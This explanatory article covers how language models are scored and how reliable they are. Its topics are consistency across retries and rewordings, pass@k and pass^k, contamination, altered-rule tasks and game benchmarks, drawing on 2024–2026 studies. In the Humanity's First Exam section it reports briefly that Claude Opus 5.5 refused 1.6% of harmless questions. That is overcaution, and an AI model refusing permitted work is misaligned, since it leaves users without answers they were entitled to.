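# Robustness, multi-step planning and calibrated self-knowledge in large language models

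## How a language model answers and how its answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Their reliability depends on three abilities. Robustness is the ability to stay correct when the wording, setting or data differ from those in the model's training or first tests. Multi-step deduction and planning require the model to keep a long chain of steps consistent until it reaches the goal. Calibrated self-knowledge means that how confident a model's answers sound matches how often they are right. A model may have one of these abilities without the others, and the score that developers usually publish does not measure them separately.

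A a simple holiday request can involve robustness, multi-step planning and calibrated self-knowledge. Suppose someone asks a model to plan three days at the lakes for two people, by train, for at most €600, and mentions that the valley line is closed until June. A usable answer has to avoid the closed line, keep the total cost within €600 and give real departure times.

### From one token to an answer

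Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one, a digit or a comma. For the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

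Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early mistake stays in the text, and later text builds on it unless the model writes a correction. The model doesn't look anything up during this procedure. A bus time appears in an answer because a time of that sort was a likely continuation.

The software usually picks the next token by sampling, or drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "9", 30% to "10" and 10% to "11" after "the replacement bus leaves at", the software will pick "10" in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature (T) makes the probabilities more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In this example, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. At temperature zero,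 the software always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding gives the same answer nearly every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times at temperature zero (where the model allowed the setting) and still saw variation, which they attributed to the hardware. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated greedy runs of an identical question differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. With sampling at temperature 0.7,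 a small open model, Qwen-3 8B, was inconsistent in 6.6% of repeats on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text. At each position, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any kind of text.

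Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce outputs and reward the good ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. There is no obvious way to automatically check the answer to a question such as which lakeside town the couple would enjoy.

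A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps help because the model does a limited amount of calculation per token, so more tokens allow more calculation, and later tokens can draw on the intermediate results. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a justification for each line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and answered "coffee bean".

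Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write to themselves before answering and can change their scores a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. Under its strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on each of four tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 8.0% on this measure with no written reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain. The effect depends heavily on the kind of question. Switching the larger Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 on visual perception tasks, presumably because the difficulty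 there is in reading the picture.

A published score means little, then, without the effort setting behind it, and most publications omit such details. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had outside coders go through model releases and evaluation papers, and only 13% of the documents stated how much effort or how many attempts the evaluators had allowed. (The exact figure deserves some caution, because the coders often disagreed with each other.)

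Models can also use tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a timetable query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues. A model that works this way over many steps, receiving the results as it goes, is called an agent. A timetable tool would give the couple a real bus time if the model called the tool and copied the right row.

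### What accuracy leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems with automatic tests. Evaluators often use another language model to grade free-text answers. Kelly and colleagues did this, then audited the answers marked wrong and found that about 3% might have deserved credit. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

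Two models can both score 80% on a hundred questions even if one gets the same eighty right every time and the other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every try. If each question is asked four times and only those with four correct answers count, the first model still gets eighty, while the second gets about forty-one. Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all k tries succeed. Rewording a question can change the result just as a retry can. The traveller could request the same trip by writing, "We have €600 and no trains run in the valley before June; can you get two of us to the lakes for three days?" A model may answer the first version with a detour by bus and the second with a train on the closed line, but a benchmark that contained only the first version would record a success.

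Benchmarks can also miss errors that arise only in long answers. In the couple's plan, fares come to €190 and two hotel nights to €280, which leaves €130 of their €600 budget. For the third day the model adds a boat trip at €70 and a dinner at €90. Both suggestions are sensible, but together they bring the total to €630. Here a late step breaks a constraint set at the beginning, and a model can't make that error on questions that take only a step or two to answer. It can therefore score highly on a benchmark of such questions and still write a plan that exceeds the budget on day three. For this reason, researchers who study planning as a formal task, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, check every action.

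The model has no bus timetable and no tool to fetch one, but it writes that the replacement bus leaves the station at 9.40. This is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact, and it reads like a sentence copied from the operator's website. Accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer zero whether the model stated it flatly or added that the couple should check the time, and most scoring rules also give zero for "I don't know". Accuracy therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers given with, for example, 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A warning would still have helped the couple, because they would have checked the website.

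These properties can improve more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and scored reliability separately from accuracy, using consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of stated confidence. Accuracy rose substantially over the period. Reliability improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark and barely improved on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The customer-service benchmark had only 26 tasks with trustworthy answer keys, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

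### Robustness and unfamiliar questions

One measure of robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio for reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that return errors. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the wording changes has a robustness of 0.75. However, the ratio compares only totals, so a model still scores 1 if it fails ten questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers ten it had failed. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class inconsistent performance across minor variations of a task as a robustness failure.

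Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The inputs may change, as when a model trained mostly on everyday English is given specialised jargon. The correct answer may also change while the input stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. The closed railway is another example, because years of web pages describe trains through the valley, and all of them are out of date until June. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends the idea to the user's goals and the available tools, which can differ from those in training even when the text of the question looks ordinary.

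An out-of-distribution query is a question unlike anything well represented in the training data. This definition is hard to apply because training data includes much of the public web, developers disclose little about its contents, and there is no agreed measure of how different a question must be. For example, a newly written word problem may have new names and numbers but follow a template that appears thousands of times online. A correct answer may therefore reflect either robustness or training on similar problems.

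Researchers can get around this by building a case small enough to control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put typos into a chosen share of the words. Because the model had seen essentially no typos in training, they were out-of-distribution beyond reasonable doubt, and the researchers could set the size of the shift. Nobody outside OpenAI can be that sure about a question put to ChatGPT, but outsiders can alter a familiar question and see whether the score drops. A drop would show that the model is sensitive to the change, but it wouldn't prove that the altered question was new to the model.

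The opposite problem is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the questions as contamination. Simple filters that look for matching strings of words miss many of these. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised the test scores of a model with 13 billion weights to the level of GPT-4, then among the strongest models.

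*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks soon become contaminated as people copy them into code repositories, forums and derived datasets. Kelly and colleagues therefore published only 112 of their 544 questions. Keeping questions private does not hide the material they are based on. If a private medical test draws its cases from published reports, a model may have been trained on those reports and can recall the answers without having seen the test. Angulo and colleagues argue that when a model's training data is secret, its contamination status should often be reported as "unknown".

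The strongest models of late 2026 are nonetheless very capable. The recent results that Kelly and colleagues list include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in its November 2026 update that some abilities were still improving exponentially and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try,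 and on average they answered every variant correctly on every try in 85.8% of families.

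## Giving the same right answer across retries and rewordings

The score falls from about 97% on a single try to 85.8% when the model must answer every variant correctly on every try. A variant is a changed version of a question that still tests the same skill. The fall has two sources. One is a lack of consistency, which means the model gives different answers to an identical prompt. The other is a lack of invariance, which means it answers one version of a question correctly every time but gets a close variant wrong every time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer usually helps with inconsistency, but it doesn't help with a variant the model always gets wrong.

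### Counting successes over several tries

Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt n times and the model answers correctly c times. The evaluator wants to know pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries is correct, and pass^k, the probability that all k are. The usual estimates come from imagining that someone draws k of the n recorded tries at random, without putting any back:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

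pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, which is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k goes up and pass^k goes down.

If a model gets five of six tries right and k is 4, its accuracy, or pass@1, is 5/6, about 83%. Any four of the six tries include at least three correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, about 33%. The other possible results for six tries are as follows.

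| Correct tries out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This method of estimating is right on average over many prompts, though it can be well off for any one of them. Here it gives 33%, while (5/6)⁴ is 48%, but the model's true success rate may differ from the five out of six observed. If the true rate were exactly 5/6, the model would get all six tries right 33% of the time, five right 40% of the time and four right 20% of the time. Weighting the values in the last column by those chances gives 48%, which matches (5/6)⁴. Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power would give an estimate that is too high on average.

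Kelly and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and pass^k to a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues for agents that use tools. These origins help explain when each is useful. A programmer with automatic tests can generate ten programs and keep one that works, so one success is enough. Someone who asks once for a bus time has no such test, and neither does a company that runs the same request thousands of times without anyone checking the results.

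For a family of four prompts, the family pass^k is the product of the four pass^k values, and the family pass@k is 1 minus the product of the four values of (1 − pass@k). Suppose a model answers correctly on all six tries for three of the prompts and on five of six tries for the fourth. It is correct on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. If it were correct on five of six tries for every prompt, its family pass^4 would be about 1%. The family pass@4 is 100% in both cases. Setting k to 1 gives one try per prompt, so it comes closest to measuring invariance alone.

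### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

The best-known test of invariance, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), uses GSM8K, a public set of over 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. It turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on these sets than on the originals. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from set to set, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst.

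Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder by adding conditions, such as a further price tier and a discount in a question about the cost of a phone call. With two added conditions, Phi-3.5-mini dropped to 44.8%, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed at 94.0%. Another test added an irrelevant clause. One question asked how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such questions and o1-preview scored 77.4%. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same problem beforehand helped only some of them. The researchers hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead replicate the steps they saw in training.

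Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, begins with how much scores vary between question sets. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will score about 80 on a set of 100, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores will differ by well over ten points through chance alone. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is less than chance would produce if all the questions were equally hard.

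The drop in accuracy is also hard to distinguish from chance for most individual models. The ICLR post compares each model's results on the original and altered questions, and finds three models significantly worse, one significantly better and 21 with no significant difference. Those 21 may still have been affected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the comparison would usually miss a true drop of five points. The post does find some evidence of a decline when it pools seven models from different families (one-sided p-values of 0.02 and 0.04, depending on which seven).

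Larger numbers may account for part of that decline. In one template, the original problem has a total of 62 toys, but the altered versions use totals from 100 to 500. The post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the new range and 86.6% with a range closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, although one template isn't enough to generalize to all 100. For Llama3-8B, the same change made less than a point of difference.

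Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight showed a significant change. They confirmed that the altered questions contain systematically larger numbers, and when they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. The remaining causes seem to differ from model to model. Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, while Gemma-2b did better when the worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading. The rerun included no recent models and none above 30 billion weights.

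Mirzadeh and colleagues reply in an appendix that most of the drops are significant under a different test. That test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, which it isn't, and they accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Small models of 2024 probably lost a few points when the numbers changed, partly because the arithmetic got harder and perhaps partly because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

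The ICLR post does find a significant drop for every model when irrelevant clauses are added, but what the drop means is disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the original questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 questions passed. One of the rejected clauses was that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which leaves some doubt about which price to use. On the questions that passed, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Since this was true even of GPT-4o, the wording of the questions seems to explain more of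 the result than the age of the models.

But that filter could have removed exactly the questions that mislead models, because a model that falls for a misleading clause may also judge the clause to be relevant. Some of the 2024 errors are also hard to explain as a different reading of the question. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 in total, and the question is how much he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90.

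### The layout of the prompt

Other researchers kept the question the same and changed only its format, such as the spacing or answer labels. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports differences of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that year. The average difference was about 10 points across more than 50 tasks and several models. For GPT-3.5, the typical gap between the best and worst format was 6.4 points. The paper recommends that evaluators publish the spread of scores over many formats instead of a single score.

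Part of the measured sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates. They first scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, which look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the option letters. They then had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 templates. Presumably it should be 1.7.) On mathematics problems, where the rigid method already recognised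 equivalent expressions, the template made little difference under either method.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is good for average accuracy on these models, but the result on a single question can still depend on the wording. In their check with human graders, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of questions, and on only 52% of a set of graduate-level science questions. On the rest, at least one template changed the outcome. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help a user who asks one question in one wording.

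### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their benchmark to measure consistency and invariance together. They started from elementary errors that users had mocked on social media, sorted these into 23 narrow skills and wrote new questions for each. A question could seed a family of variants only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and was answered wrongly at least once in four tries by at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The failure also had to look absurd for so strong a model. To make variants, the team renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the picture, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. In one family, the model is shown a few coloured words and must list the colour of each word's second letter. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letters, the vowels or the second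 consonants.

Four people then tried each of the 315 seeds with pen and paper, without calculators or web search. They got 80.3% right, and the typical question took a minute and a half. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar defects. This left 136 families of four prompts, 79 of which include images. Human accuracy on the remaining seeds was 90.8%, but it could not have been below 75%, because at least three of the four people had solved each one.

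Eighteen models answered each prompt six times without tools, for a total of 58,752 answers. Selected results, each at the model's highest tested effort, show that the gaps between models widen as the measure gets stricter.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
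| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column requires 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Part of that gap comes from refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, although the questions are harmless, and counting the refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

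### From 97% to 86%

Gemini 4 Carbon is right on 95.6% of single tries. If its errors fell at random over tries and prompts, it would get all 16 answers right (four tries on each of four prompts) in 0.956¹⁶, or 49%, of families. It actually does so in 80.5%, because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts. A prompt that fails all six of its tries lowers accuracy a lot but prevents only one family from being fully correct. As a result, all four tries succeed on 93.8% of prompts, compared with 84% if errors were random. If the four prompts in a family failed independently of each other, 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families would be fully correct. The remaining three points arise because failures are slightly more likely to fall within the same family.

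Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from prompts that it got right on only some tries. This split varies widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's three single-prompt measures are almost equal, so it gets nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass@4 and pass^4 are 31 points apart, because it gets many prompts right on some tries and wrong on others.

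A model's failure on one member of a family only weakly predicts failure on the others, even though all four need the same skill. The correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models, where 1 would mean that a model always passed or failed all four prompts together. Among families with any failure, 61% to 85% had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on every try. Models from different companies also failed on the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that prompt, compared with 11 in 324 tries on the other three combined.

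This makes "sensitive to rewording" a slightly misleading description. Many variants have a new picture and a new answer, so one of them may contain a harder detail, such as a half-hidden object. The selection also favours this pattern, because a variant could enter the benchmark only if some model had failed on it.

Kelly and colleagues infer that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of the underlying ability, citing a family pass@4 of 99.3% to 100%. That measure can't support the conclusion, because one correct answer out of 16 counts as a pass. A model could get three of the four prompts wrong every time and still score 100%. The single-prompt figures are more informative, and they imply that the top five models would fail all four tries on 1.6% to 3.0% of prompts. The models may be unable to solve some of those prompts as written, even if they can solve others in the same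 family.

### Pictures and reasoning effort

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Most often the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, agreed on 84% of cases and arrived at nearly the same share for perception. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so some concentration was to be expected, but per prompt this still makes errors at least about twice as frequent where there is a picture. Many answers missed narrowly. Of 303 counting failures, 173 were near misses, typically off by one. (In 8% of wrong answers the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, a failure that altered versions of well-known puzzles bring out.)

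More written reasoning mainly makes models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3% of families at low effort and in 67.6% at maximum effort, while its family pass@4 was above 99% at both settings. On average over all 18 models, high effort added 28.5 points on questions about following strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures, a contrast that Gemini 4 Carbon also showed.

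Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at the highest setting, so it gained nothing from the extra effort. But each developer defines "low" for itself. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon still wrote an average of 787 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 32 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 14 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost 18 points. Companies count these tokens differently, and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points with 65 tokens, so the number of reasoning tokens is only loosely related to the points lost.

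### Questions chosen because models failed them

These percentages don't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary easy tasks, because the seeds were selected for having produced errors. Five models tried each seed four times, giving it 20 chances to produce an error. A question that every model got wrong on 5% of tries would have a 64% chance of producing at least one error, compared with 2% for a question with an error rate of 0.1%. The procedure therefore keeps troublesome questions and discards nearly all of those that models answer reliably, which are presumably most of what people ask. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% means that it handles most of the cases where earlier models made errors, not that it will fail one in thirteen everyday requests.

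Selecting questions based on the errors of particular older models could also exaggerate progress. GPT-5.5, one of those models, scored 51.7% on the strict family measure, 40 points below GPT-6.2 Astra. Its use in the selection probably lowered its score only slightly, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used, scored only 54.2%.

The human baseline is imperfect too, and people did worst in the category where models did best. On the 315 candidate seeds, people correctly answered 76% of the mathematical and rule-following questions and 84% of the visual ones. The 18 models scored 98% and 83% on the seeds in the final set. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Three of four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened, and three of four added or missed a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.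 A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the person rather than the question.

Each person answered a seed once and nobody tried the variants, so there is no measured human score to compare with the 92.4%. If human errors were independent and occurred at the final seeds' 9% rate, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is surely higher, because people differ in skill, some questions are harder than others, and someone who has solved a puzzle once tends to remember how.

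## Coping when the rules, facts or setting change

The variants that Kelly and colleagues wrote change the details of a question but not the task. Sometimes the task itself changes, and a method that used to work gives a wrong answer.

A prompt may alter a familiar rule. In base 9, for example, a column carries once it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. A well-known riddle may lose the constraint that made it hard. In the usual version of one, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, but a model may still recite the usual seven. The world may have changed since training, as with the closed valley railway. An agent may also face a new environment, such as a game without instructions, where it has to find out what the buttons do and what counts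 as winning.

These cases differ in where the model can find the information it needs. The base-9 prompt includes the rule, so the model only has to apply it. The altered riddle also contains the change, but nothing draws attention to it. If the railway closure isn't in the prompt, the model has to look it up or at least warn that its information may be old. In the game, the agent can learn the rules only by acting.

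### Arithmetic in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of altered rules. It treats a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under conditions w. For addition, w includes the number base. Most text online assumes the same default conditions, such as base 10. A "counterfactual" task changes one of these conditions but keeps the general procedure. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

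The study covers 11 such tasks. In one, models worked with ThonPy, an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In others, they placed chords on a guitar with retuned strings, or judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops swapped places.

A model could fail these tasks because it misunderstood the instructions, so the researchers added a much easier question about each altered rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that answers 20 when given 18 has understood when to carry.

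GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the altered rules, with some arithmetic scores falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the easy checks of whether it understood the new rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its drop. The weaker models failed some checks, which makes their results harder to interpret. Most scores were still better than chance, and models that did well on the default tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite.

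The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. The study has no human scores for comparison. It predicts that people would also do worse under time pressure but could recover with enough time, which is plausible but untested there.

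### Altered rules since 2025

Later tests show the same weakness in small and medium-sized models. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the normal rules. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, began to adapt as the prompt included more examples of the new rule, but still gave normal-arithmetic answers more often than chance. Less capable models gave them at a high rate even with many examples. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when questions contained premises contrary to fact, and that of one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

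Other studies use "counterfactual" for a different skill. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and turns 4 into 11. To work out what it would have returned for 6, a model must first infer that the hidden number is 7, which gives 13. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares questions like this with versions that reveal the hidden value. Reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on programming questions when given the value, but answered fewer than half correctly when they had to infer it. This shows a weakness in working backwards from a result, a separate problem from falling back on a familiar rule.

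*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests how well six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, trace the consequences of open-ended "what if" premises. All were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine what follows. Open-ended scenarios have less definite answers than base-9 addition, so the scores depend more on how the answers are graded.

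None of these studies reruns the original 11 tasks on the leading models of late 2026, and the gap on those tasks has probably narrowed a lot. Some of the questions in Kelly and colleagues' study require a model to manipulate symbols by a stated rule and ignore what the symbols mean. GPT-6.2 Astra answered every variant correctly on every try in 98.3% of the mathematical and rule-following question families, which include these questions.

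### Familiar riddles and outdated facts

A model that follows an announced rule can still overlook an unannounced change. In 8% of wrong answers, or about 440 of the 58,752 tries (0.8%), models solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. The 0.8% isn't the failure rate on altered riddles, because most questions in the benchmark are of other kinds. The 8% is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed answer for each combination of prompt and model, and Kelly and colleagues assumed that the other failures on that prompt had the same cause. They spot-checked the labels but did not have people validate them.

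Giving the standard answer to an altered riddle can be reasonable, because people often misquote riddles and the user may have meant the original. The response would then need to include that assumption. If the model instead explains why the farmer must bring the goat back, when the prompt specifies that everything fits in the boat, the answer is wrong under either reading.

More careful reasoning can't fix outdated knowledge, because it can't supply a fact that the model never received. Pretraining data ends at some date, known as the training cutoff. If a railway closed after that date, the model's weights contain nothing about the closure. If it closed shortly before, the data contains only a few announcements of the closure but years of timetables and travel guides, so the model may still be more likely to describe the railway as open. The model also can't tell how old its information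 is unless the surrounding software puts today's date in the prompt.

### Games without instructions

The most prominent test of learning on the spot is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025.

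ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the grids with games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. The paper is from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell, but nobody tells the player what these actions do or what the goal is. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that infer a game's rules and write them down as a program. Another 110 games are private.

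The score compares the agent's number of moves with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h moves and the agent takes a moves, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

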